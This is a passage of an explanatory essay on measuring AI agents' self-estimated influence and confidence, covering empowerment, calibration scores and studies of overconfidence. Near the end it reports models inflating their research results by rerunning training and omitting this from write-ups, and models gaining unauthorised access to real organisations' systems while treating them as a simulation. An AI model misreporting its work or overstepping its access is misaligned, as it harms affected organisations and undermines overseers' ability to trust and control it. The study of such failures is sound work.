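Here A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and p(a) gives the probability of choosing each possible sequence. The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits of information the sensor reading gives about which actions the agent took. When every action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

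For example, a robot on a grid might be able to sense its position and either move one square north, south, east or west or stay put. On open floor it can reach five squares in one move, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. It can reach three squares from a corner (1.6 bits), two from the end of a corridor (1 bit), and only one if walls surround it (0 bits). Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, reproduce a map of a 10-by-10 maze in which empowerment over five moves ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares).

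Unlike influence on one outcome, empowerment depends on the best possible choice of actions, so a robot that never moves has as much of it as one that explores. It also covers everything the agent can sense, although researchers can restrict the sensors to the parts of the world that matter, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) allows. Even then, empowerment does not distinguish making an outcome more likely from making it less likely. If the support agent can only reply or not reply, and senses only whether the ticket is resolved, its empowerment is about 0.003 bits. An agent whose replies lowered the resolution rate from 80% to 75% would have the same empowerment.

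A large value can also be irrelevant to what a person wants. Ten switches that each control a lamp give someone in a locked room 10 bits of empowerment, while a single switch that opens the door gives 1 bit. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig prove more generally that a person who can reliably attain any of many different goals must have some empowerment, but that empowerment can be large even when the person can attain none of those goals.

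The same problem appears with language-model agents. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a version of empowerment based on the actions an agent actually tends to take. It correlated strongly with task performance in three of four web-browsing domains (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94), but there was no clear relationship in the fourth. One model had high empowerment but poor results on Reddit tasks because it went to outside websites in 40% of its runs. In a customer-service test, smaller models made up invalid tool calls, and the variety of resulting error messages counted as influence.

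The measure picked out moments when an agent gained new options. Entering valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative score comes from the approximation. The measure could help a supervisor notice when an agent gains access it shouldn't have, even if nobody has listed the relevant actions in advance.

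## Asking an agent for its estimate and scoring the answer

Asking an agent how often the outcome will happen if it acts, and how often it will happen under the baseline, gives both its predicted success and its self-estimated influence. Scoring the answers takes more care because an agent can improve some scores just by giving lower numbers. In the main study of whether coding agents can predict success, all three models were far too optimistic, and their estimates barely separated the tasks that succeeded from those that failed.

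### Wording the questions

A tester could ask the support agent from the earlier example: "Out of 100 tickets like this one, how many will customers mark as resolved within a week if you send your reply? How many if nobody replies?" The first answer is the agent's predicted success, and the first minus the second is its self-estimated influence. An agent that answers 80 and 75 estimates its influence at 5 percentage points. The questions specify the outcome, the deadline and the baseline, so the agent estimates the same quantity that the tester measures.

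The alternative is to ask directly how much difference the reply makes, as the researchers asked the traders. The answers depend heavily on the scale. In the second experiment of *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (Ng, Lee and Lovibond, 2023), 239 people watched a machine that gave electric shocks half the time, whether its light was on or off. People who used a scale from "no effect" to "definitely causes shock" gave the light an average of 43 out of 100. Others, whose scale also ran down to "definitely prevents shock", gave it an average of 17. Everyone then estimated how many shocks would come in 100 observations with the light on and in 100 with it off. The two estimates differed by only 8 points in the first group and 4 in the second.

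A one-sided scale inflates the average because nobody can give a negative answer to offset someone else's positive one, people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and random answers average 50 instead of zero. The comparison with the two frequency questions is only approximate, since a rating of 43 isn't a claim of 43 percentage points. Asking two questions also doesn't eliminate the illusion. In the first experiment the light was on in three-quarters of the rounds, so people saw few rounds without it and underestimated how often the shock came in those rounds. Their two answers differed by 24 and 30 points, although the true difference was again zero.

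Language models may have a similar problem with scales. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked three older models to rate treatments that made no difference, from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (totally effective). All three gave average ratings well above zero, but Carro and colleagues warn that models may avoid extreme answers, and the correct answer was 0, the lowest possible rating. In *Context and Time in Causal Learning*, Msetfi, Wade and Murphy (2013) had people rate how much their own action controlled an outcome from −100 to +100, so "no control" was in the middle of the scale.

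A direct question on that kind of scale is worth adding to the two frequency questions. In the second shock experiment, people estimated both frequencies nearly correctly but still rated the light as a cause. A tester who only subtracts one frequency estimate from the other could miss an illusion that appears when the agent judges the difference directly.

The phrase "tickets like this one" matters most once the agent knows the outcome. If its replies rescue 5 tickets in every 100 and spoil none, they caused 5 of the 80 resolutions, or about 6%. If they rescue 15 and spoil 10, their influence is the same, but they caused 15 of the 80 resolutions, or about 19%. Random assignment can't distinguish these two cases, so a tester who asks "Did your reply resolve this ticket?" may be unable to score the answer.

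Questions about predicted success also need precise terms. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) defines 100 as total certainty and 70 as "moderately confident". That phrase is open to interpretation, so a more precise question would ask how many of 100 similar tasks the agent would complete successfully. The question should also define success, for example as passing tests that the agent can't see.

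Modest changes in wording probably matter less than changes of scale. *Look It Up* (2025) tried two phrasings on 100 queries with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. The phrasings therefore ranked the queries similarly, but the correlation would have been just as high if one phrasing had raised every answer by ten points. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions of the question and found that stated confidence was less stable when the question changed. The safest approach is to ask every agent in a comparison exactly the same question.

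Testers may do better to ask an agent about something other than its confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models do 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. The reported gains are somewhat overstated because they come from the best of the seven ratings for each model, but effort was the best predictor often enough that the pattern is unlikely to be luck. An effort rating isn't a probability, though, so a tester would need past results to convert it into one.

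### Choosing a scale

Most testers ask for a number from 0 to 100, but models use very little of that range. Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond 0–100* that each of six models gave its three most common numbers in 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right 85% of the time when it did.

A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better for every model. Dai and Wang measured how much of the available information about right and wrong answers each model's confidence captured, where 1 means all of it. The 0-to-20 scale raised this from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 made the confidence ratings less informative, because they still clustered near the top. The questions were exam-style, so the same scale may not be best for long agent tasks.

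An agent's habit of repeating favourite numbers is a bigger problem for estimating influence than for predicting success. An agent that says 95 to almost everything will say 95 both with and without its reply, which looks like a claim of zero influence but is only a habit of rounding. The 0-to-20 scale moves in steps of 5 percentage points, so an agent can't use it to claim an influence of 2 points. Averaging several answers might help if they vary enough.

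### Three scores and three agents

Researchers usually score predicted success in three ways, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) applies all of them to complete agent runs. The first, calibration error, sorts the estimates into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the average estimate in each bin with the actual success rate there:

calibration error = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |success rate in bin m − average estimate in bin m|

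Here nₘ is the number of tasks in bin m and N is the total. A calibration error of zero is perfect, and if the estimates are too high in every bin, calibration error equals overconfidence. The error can be unstable when answers cluster on a few numbers, because most bins are almost empty and a small change in the bin boundaries can move many answers to a different bin at once.

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

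AUROC = P(f_success > f_failure) + ½ P(f_success = f_failure)

The Brier score is the average squared distance between each estimate fᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better. If the true probability of success is p, an agent that states f has an expected score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. An agent therefore does best by stating its honest probability, which also makes the score suitable for training.

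Suppose three agents each attempt tasks of which half succeed.

| Agent | Estimates | Overconfidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 90% | +40 points | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| B | Always 50% | 0 points | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 90% on successes, 70% on failures | +30 points | 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 |

Agent B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every task the same estimate, so it can't help anyone choose among tasks. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about constant forecasts in general in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Agent C is badly overconfident, yet a supervisor who learned to accept only the tasks it rated at 90% would never accept a failure. C's calibration error is still no better than that of Agent A, which is also overconfident and whose estimates are useless for choosing tasks.

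The Brier score rates B and C equally because it combines two qualities. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + p(1 − p)

Miscalibration is like calibration error, but with the gaps squared. Resolution is the average squared gap between the success rate at each estimate and the overall success rate, so it is higher when an agent's estimates separate likely successes from unlikely ones. The last part depends only on the overall success rate, and is 0.25 here. For B the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. For C it is 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.25, because C's overconfidence adds as much to the sum as its sorting subtracts.

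C's problem is easy to fix. Someone with a record of C's past results could replace 90% with 100% and 70% with 0%, and the Brier score would fall to zero. No such replacement helps B, because B gives the same answer to every task.

### Asking before or after the task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the main study of real agents. It used 100 programming tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. The tasks are difficult, requiring changes to about 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted them, and separate copies of each model estimated the probability of success.

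One copy made its estimate before the attempt, after reading the task and the existing code. Another made its estimate after the attempt, when it could see the proposed change. A third also saw the proposed change but was told to look for bugs before estimating. None of the copies could run code.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
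| Predicted before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

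Estimates made before the attempt discriminated slightly better for all three models, even though the copies that made them had less information. None of these differences is individually statistically significant. The agreement among models adds a little evidence, but if timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all favor the same timing a quarter of the time. Most of the AUROC intervals also include 0.5, so most of these estimates may be no better than chance.

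Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. For a change to a web browser's dark mode, the copy that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it had no way to look up. The copy that saw the finished code called the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the attempt failed. The explanation fits this example well, but the data don't establish it.

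In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) also found that models were overconfident. They asked for estimates before a task and after each step, partly to see whether models would turn down work when failure was costly. Agents aren't optimistic about everything, though. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) found that agents mostly overestimated how long a task would take them, whereas people tend to underestimate it.

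### Doubt during the task

Estimates made partway through a task could be especially useful, since a supervisor could stop a failing run early. Kaddour and colleagues therefore showed copies of each model the run so far, after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, and asked them to predict whether it would succeed. Average predicted success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude.

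The drop in confidence was almost useless for predicting which runs would fail, because it was similar in successful and failing runs. Only Claude showed a statistically significant relationship (r = −0.20, p = 0.04), and its confidence fell more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). By the last checkpoint, Claude was underconfident, predicting a 17% success rate against an actual 27%, and its AUROC for distinguishing successes from failures had fallen from 0.62 to 0.52.

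Gemini may be an exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. But it succeeded on only 22 of its 100 tasks, so the margin of error on the 0.64 is about ±0.14 by a standard approximation. The size of its drop in confidence also did not significantly predict the outcome.

Lin and colleagues compared agents' stated confidence with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. In runs of up to 50 steps with four models, stated confidence did not consistently outperform the baseline. Testers should include such a baseline, because an agent whose confidence simply falls as a run gets longer may seem to be judging its own work.

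Lin and colleagues show that accurate estimates for each step don't guarantee an accurate estimate for the whole task. Suppose an agent correctly estimates that it has a 95% chance of getting each step of a 20-step task right. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 36% if mistakes are independent, but 95% if they always occur together. A tester who wants to know how likely the agent is to complete the whole task therefore has to ask for that estimate directly.

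### Asking for bugs, and what lower estimates prove

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made every model less overconfident than it was in an ordinary review after the task. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, a small, sensible-looking change to a library website had failed, but an ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of having worked. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

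Lower calibration error doesn't show that the reviewers had learned to spot failures. If every estimate is too high, lowering them all by the same amount brings them closer to the success rate but leaves their order, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. Subtracting 40 points from each of agent A's estimates gives agent B's estimates, which are perfectly calibrated but no better at predicting which tasks will fail.

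Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the bug search had added information by comparing how far estimates fell on successful and failed tasks. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.70). Their AUROC went from 0.58 to 0.55, a change well within the margin of error. The search lowered GPT's estimates overall without making them better at identifying failures.

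Simple rescaling improved GPT's calibration much more. Kaddour and colleagues took the estimates from the ordinary review and applied Platt scaling, which replaces each estimate s with:

rescaled estimate = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Fitting a and b requires a record of past results. As long as a is positive, rescaling preserves the order of the estimates, so AUROC can't change. Rescaling reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug search had a calibration error of 0.30 and cost $0.52 per task, more than twice the $0.23 for an ordinary review.

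The 0.01 probably understates the error on new tasks. In a fresh sample of 100 tasks, chance alone would typically move the success rate by about 4 points, so an error this small suggests that the fit and the test used the same tasks. Even an error of 0.05 would be far better than 0.30, so the argument still holds. When estimates barely distinguish successes from failures, as with GPT's, the fitted a will be close to zero and almost every task will get an estimate near 35%, which makes the rescaled agent a version of agent B. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports the same pattern in another set of agent tasks, where Platt scaling hardly changed AUROC but greatly changed a score that, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities.

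The bug search may have added information for the other two models. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Their AUROCs rose by 6 and 9 points, respectively. The difference in the fall between failures and successes is not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so a larger study would have to confirm it.

Calibration and discrimination can also move in opposite directions. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of the estimates made before and after each task, overconfidence rose to 44 points for GPT and 46 for Claude, but AUROC was 0.68 and 0.65, the highest of any method for those models. The lower of the two estimates was better calibrated but ranked the tasks worse. These differences may also be noise, but choosing a method by calibration alone would have ruled out the one that seemed to rank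 tasks best.

A person who knew only a model's average success rate, and nothing about the tasks, would have had a better Brier score than the agent by always forecasting that rate. This constant forecast would have scored 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores from any of the methods were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

### The acting agent or a separate copy

A separate copy of the agent usually gives a better estimate than the agent that has just done the work. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models identical answers to exam questions, presented either as the model's own earlier response or as the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence.

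That alone might be a uniform shift in the ratings, but there is evidence that ranking gets worse too. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models were worse at telling working code from faulty code when they rated it in the conversation where they had written it (AUROC 0.89 to 0.92) than in a fresh one (0.99).

Asking a fresh copy doesn't remove overconfidence. Every estimate in the programming study came from a fresh copy, and the estimates were still too high. Using a different model may not remove it either. In a small comparison with 25 tasks, GPT's estimates averaged 23 points higher for its own solutions than for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 19 points higher for GPT's solutions than for its own. All four averages were far above the actual success rates.

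Whether to ask the acting agent or a fresh copy also depends on the purpose of the question. For a forecast, a tester can show a fresh copy the proposed reply and ask how many customers will mark the ticket as resolved with and without it. To find out whether the acting agent has an illusion of control, the tester has to ask that agent in the conversation where it did the work. Comparing the two answers shows how much of the claimed influence comes from having done the work.

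### Scoring an estimate of influence

A tester can see whether a task succeeded, but can't measure the agent's influence on a single ticket, because the agent either replied or didn't, and the result of the other option is unknown. The two frequency questions partly solve this problem. If a coin flip decides whether the agent replies to each ticket, the tester can compute one Brier score for the first answer, using the tickets where the agent replied, and another for the second answer, using the rest. The agent then does best by answering both questions honestly.

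Small errors are hard to detect this way. Suppose the true figures are 80% with a reply and 75% without. One agent answers 80% and 75%, and another answers 80% for both. On tickets without a reply, their expected Brier scores are 0.1875 and 0.19. A tester would need about 2,350 of those tickets to detect the difference four times in five.

It is more practical to compare the average estimate for a group of tickets with the measured influence for that group. Because the measurement also contains error, an agent that stated its true influence exactly would still typically seem to be wrong by about 1.8 points with 1,090 tickets under each option. The tester can correct for this by subtracting the square of that figure, about 3.2, from the average squared error. No correction is needed in a simulated task where the tester sets the influence.

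As with predicted success, the tester should assess the level of the estimates separately from their order. Suppose an agent's true influence is 0, 20 and 40 points in three groups of tasks, and it claims 30, 50 and 70. It overrates itself by 30 points in every group, but its estimates still rank the groups correctly, so a supervisor can use them to tell where its work matters most.

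## Tests of whether models overrate or underrate their influence

Language models have overrated influence in several tests and underrated it in some real incidents. In the studies closest to the trader task, researchers asked models how likely they were to succeed or how well a medicine works, or watched them gamble. Each study leaves out part of the task, because none had a model rate the effect of its own actions when the researchers knew the true effect.

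### Predicted success with cues of skill

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests 20 language models for 30 biases from psychology. In each test, the model answers two nearly identical questions in separate calls. In the test for the illusion of control, the model estimates how likely it is to succeed at an activity that normally succeeds half the time, and one version of the question adds cues of skill. If the model gives a higher estimate with the cues, the increase is counted as bias.

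Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the added wording made no difference. In its simplest form, the score for a test like this one is:

score = (answer with cues − answer without) / larger of the two answers

The score depends on the starting percentage as well as the size of the rise, so a rise from 50% to 60% scores 0.17 and a rise from 20% to 30% scores 0.33. Malberg and colleagues found evidence of each of the 30 biases in at least some of the 20 models, so some models became more optimistic when the question hinted at skill.

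That is weak evidence of an illusion of control. The models were asked to predict success, which they can do without considering what would happen if they did nothing. The scenarios also cast the model as a manager in some industry, so it is predicting a fictional person's success rather than its own. Skill also often does improve results. If experienced managers succeed 60% of the time, a model that raises its prediction from 50% to 60% has used the cue correctly but still gets a score of 0.17. In the traders' task, by contrast, the keys had no effect, so any influence the traders saw in them was an error.

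The 20 models are all at least two years old. For newer models, the more useful evidence is what they write about their own work, which also tends to be overstated.

### Rating a medicine that does nothing

Carro and colleagues asked models to judge the influence of a treatment, not their own influence. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients one by one and stating whether each patient took the treatment and whether they recovered. They told the model to act as a doctor or medical researcher and rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where 50 meant quite effective. The correct answer was always 0, because in every scenario patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment.

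| Model | Average rating | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

These are large errors. The share of zeros is less informative than the averages, because the paper in one place describes the scale as 1 to 100, and a model that took this literally would never answer 0. Reluctance to use the ends of a scale could also explain a rating of 5 or 10, but it is unlikely to explain a rating of 75.

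Prior knowledge doesn't explain the ratings either. Some scenarios used real drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, and a model could reasonably rate paracetamol as effective whatever a short list of patients suggested. But others used made-up names, such as "Glimber medicine" for "Drizzlemorn disorder", and the models rated those treatments no lower and, if anything, slightly higher.

A better defence of the models is that a short list of patients can't prove a treatment useless. If 50 patients took it, 50 didn't, and 40% of each group recovered, the 95% margin of error on the difference in recovery rates is about ±19 percentage points. A doctor who expects most medicines to help a little could reasonably estimate a small positive effect, but it is hard to see how the same reasoning would support a rating of "quite effective" or higher.

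The result's implications for agents are less clear. The models took no action in these scenarios, so a bias toward their own actions would not explain the error. They seem to have failed at comparing the groups, since they could have counted the recoveries in each and found no difference. An agent that reads a log of its own actions has to make the same comparison, and could get it wrong for the same reason. Carro and colleagues suggest having models reason through the problem before answering. Current models usually do this, and I expect many of them would count correctly when the patients are listed.

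### Gambling on a slot machine

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a simulated slot machine. A model started each game with $100 and could bet or stop. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying back three times the stake, so a dollar returned 90 cents on average and the best policy was to stop at once. Across 32 different prompts, each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it chose its own bets, from $5 to $100.

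| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets | Bankrupt with self-chosen bets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% |

A model could not influence whether a bet won by changing its size, because the chance of winning was 30% for any stake. But it had complete control over whether it risked bankruptcy, since it could stop before the first bet. Nobody asked the models to estimate their influence over either outcome, so any illusion about it has to be inferred from their behaviour or written reasoning.

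The behaviour is ambiguous. Part of the gap in the table arises because a player with $100 has to lose at least ten $10 bets to go bankrupt, and GPT-4o mini stopped after fewer than two on average. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison with three of the models. On average, the models went bankrupt in 7% of games when the only bet on offer was $70, and in 53% when they could bet any amount up to $70, even though they bet less each time. GPT-4o mini often refused to play for a fixed $70, which accounts for some of the difference, but Gemini played every game under both rules and its bankruptcy rate still rose from 20% to 62%.

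A further test with Llama separated the effect of choosing a bet from the effect of changing it. Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed $70 stake, 5% when it picked a stake once and had to keep it, and 85% when it could pick again every round. Choosing once made very little difference here, unlike in Langer's lottery experiment, so the cause is more likely to be something models do in response to results, such as trying to win back losses. This may or may not involve a belief that the next bet will go better because of how they place it.

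Models also went bankrupt when told the odds. Among prompts of similar length, stating both the 30% chance of winning and the threefold payout lowered the bankruptcy rate by only 5 to 8 percentage points. A player who knows the odds can still keep betting, so bankruptcy is poor evidence of a mistaken belief about influence.

Lee and colleagues looked for such beliefs directly by searching the models' reasoning for set phrases. For the illusion of control, these include "my strategy", mentions of skill, and claims to be able to beat or time the machine. The researchers chose the phrases before the search but did not check the matches against human judgment. The search would count "My strategy is to stop now" as an illusion of control, even though stopping is the best possible play.

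All six models used language from this wider list of gambling beliefs more often when the prompt told them to set their own goal. The increase was between 3 and 42 points after the researchers removed expressions that the instruction itself could have prompted. The illusion of control was one of the two categories that accounted for most of the increase. Games with a self-set goal also tended to last longer, which gives any expression more chances to appear.

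Individual passages are more convincing than the counts. Claude 3.5 Haiku noticed that its last two $5 bets had won and that the $10 bets just before and after them had lost, and concluded that smaller bets might help. If two of four bets win by chance, the probability that they are the two small ones is one in six.

### Overstated accounts of an agent's own results

Newer and much more capable models have overstated what their own work achieved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared the models' methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

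This is close to a test of influence, because the value of a new method is the score with it minus the score without it. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for the extra time it took, and Fable's method achieved no improvement. Both models still reported inflated results, partly because they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the good ones.

Suppose a new method has no effect, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above the average. Anyone who compares that run with a single run of the old method will usually see a gain and credit it to the new method.

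The transcripts show that both models recognised that repeated runs would inflate their scores, so it would be a mistake to attribute the reported gains to an illusion of control. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. A model that reports a gain from a method it knows is useless is making a false statement, but may still have an accurate belief about its influence.

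This problem was smaller in the trader study, because traders had nothing obvious to gain by claiming to control a line on a screen. Agents often give their accounts at the end of a task in which they were meant to get a good result. A tester who wants to know what an agent believes should ask it separately, in a setting where a high answer brings no reward, and compare the reply with the write-up. Someone deciding whether to rely on the write-up has to consider both errors.

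Two later models showed the same pattern, so it seems less likely to be an accident. Both had probably seen the human method in training. Claude Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, although the change contributed little to its score, and GPT-6 Astra built on part of the published method without mentioning it. These results all come from one research task, so they provide little evidence of how often agents overstate their influence in ordinary work.

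### When models underrated their real effects

In several incidents in 2026, models underrated their influence. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems four times during security tests. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

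The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to the company's own operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

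The relevant outcome for measuring influence is harm to a real organisation. An agent in a true simulation has no influence on that outcome, while an agent on the open internet may have a great deal. Nobody asked the models to put a number on their influence, but a model that treats a real company's system as part of a simulation acts as if it had no influence on the company. Its predicted success could still have been accurate, since it might correctly expect to get into a system and be wrong only about whose system it was.

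Some of the error was reasonable, since the instructions were false and the models had no particular reason to distrust them. Realistic details are also common in simulated security exercises, so finding one is only weak evidence of being outside. But weak evidence adds up. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees several things that are together 20 times as likely if the systems are real:

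odds that the systems are real = (1 / 99) × 20 ≈ 0.20

That is a probability of about 17% that the system is real. If the next action would certainly harm a real system and do nothing in a simulated one, the model should have raised its estimate of its influence on real harm from 1 percentage point to 17. Few people would take a 17% risk of breaking into a stranger's computer to finish an exercise.

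The incidents can't show how often agents wrongly think their actions don't matter. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity, but it was looking for signs of internet access and serious consequences, not mistaken beliefs. An agent with this mistaken belief will usually do no harm, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

Even four cases are enough to count against treating low estimates as safe. An agent that claims little influence over the result it wants may be less likely to overreach, but one that gives a low estimate of its side effects has one less reason to stop. An autonomy gate that let agents act whenever they claimed to have little effect would have allowed these actions because the agents' claims were wrong. Testers should therefore ask about harmful outcomes separately and check any answer of "none".

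### How an agent can mistake its choices for evidence

An agent may also overrate its choices because of how it learned to make them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyses agents built on sequence models, which learn from recorded sequences to predict what comes next, as language models do. Such an agent acts by producing a likely next step, which then becomes part of the record it uses to predict the step after that.

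An agent can misjudge its chances of success when the records it learns from come from experts who knew something it doesn't. Suppose there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right one. Anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can be sure that the prize is there. An agent that has learned from the expert but doesn't know where the prize is will pick a box at random. If it treats its own pick as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's, it will be certain of finding the prize when its chance is only 50%.

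Ortega and colleagues show the same effect in a longer game with five levers, a standard problem called a multi-armed bandit. One lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The agent isn't told which lever is best, so it starts by giving each a 20% chance.

If an expert pulls lever 3, the odds that lever 3 is the best go up by a factor of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. When the agent itself pulls lever 3, the pull tells it nothing and only the result is informative. A win multiplies the odds by 3 and a loss divides them by 3. Bayes's rule then gives these beliefs that lever 3 is the best:

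| | Correct belief | Belief if the agent's own pull counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After the pull, before the result | 20% | 60% |
| After a loss | 8% | 33% |
| After a win | 43% | 82% |

In the third row, the agent pulls a lever, loses, and ends up more confident in that lever than it was at the start. It will then tend to pull the lever again, which adds more false evidence.

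The mistake also creates an illusion of control in the sense used here. After picking lever 3, the agent assigns a 55% chance of a payout to that lever and 30% to any other, so it would estimate the influence of its choice at 25 percentage points. Based on the information available to it, every lever has a 35% chance, so choosing lever 3 has no influence on the chance of a payout.

Ortega and colleagues simulated three games of 20 pulls in which the agent made the mistake. In one, the agent pulled the same wrong lever 19 times although it won only five times. In another, it mostly pulled a different wrong lever, and in the third it happened to find the right one. In three games without the mistake, the agent tried more levers early and had settled on the best one by the end. The six games are only an illustration, and the calculation doesn't depend on them.

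The same thing could happen in ordinary work. Suppose human support staff write "I've fixed your account" only after checking that the fix worked. An agent that has learned from their messages might write the sentence without checking, then treat it as evidence that the account is fixed. The mechanism could presumably produce underestimates too. An agent that writes "this is only a simulation" might treat its own sentence as support for the idea, although there is no evidence that this happened in the 2026 incidents.

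It is unclear how much this affects current agents. Ortega and colleagues note that the effect is small when the agent's observations reveal most of what the expert knew, as they might when it runs a program and reads the error messages. Developers also train many agents on the results of their own actions, which should teach them that picking an option doesn't make it good. The risk is probably greatest where feedback is slow or ambiguous, which is also where people would most like to rely on the agent's own account.

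### A trader task for agents

A direct test would give an agent a simulated line on a chart and a command that may or may not affect it. In each round the agent either sends the command or waits, and then sees whether the line rises. The tester sets the true influence by fixing how often the line rises in each case:

| Condition | Rises after the command | Rises after waiting | True influence |
|---|---|---|---|
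| Zero, line rarely rises | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| Zero, line often rises | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Medium, line rarely rises | 50% | 10% | +40 points |
| Medium, line often rises | 90% | 50% | +40 points |
| High | 85% | 5% | +80 points |
| Harmful | 20% | 60% | −40 points |

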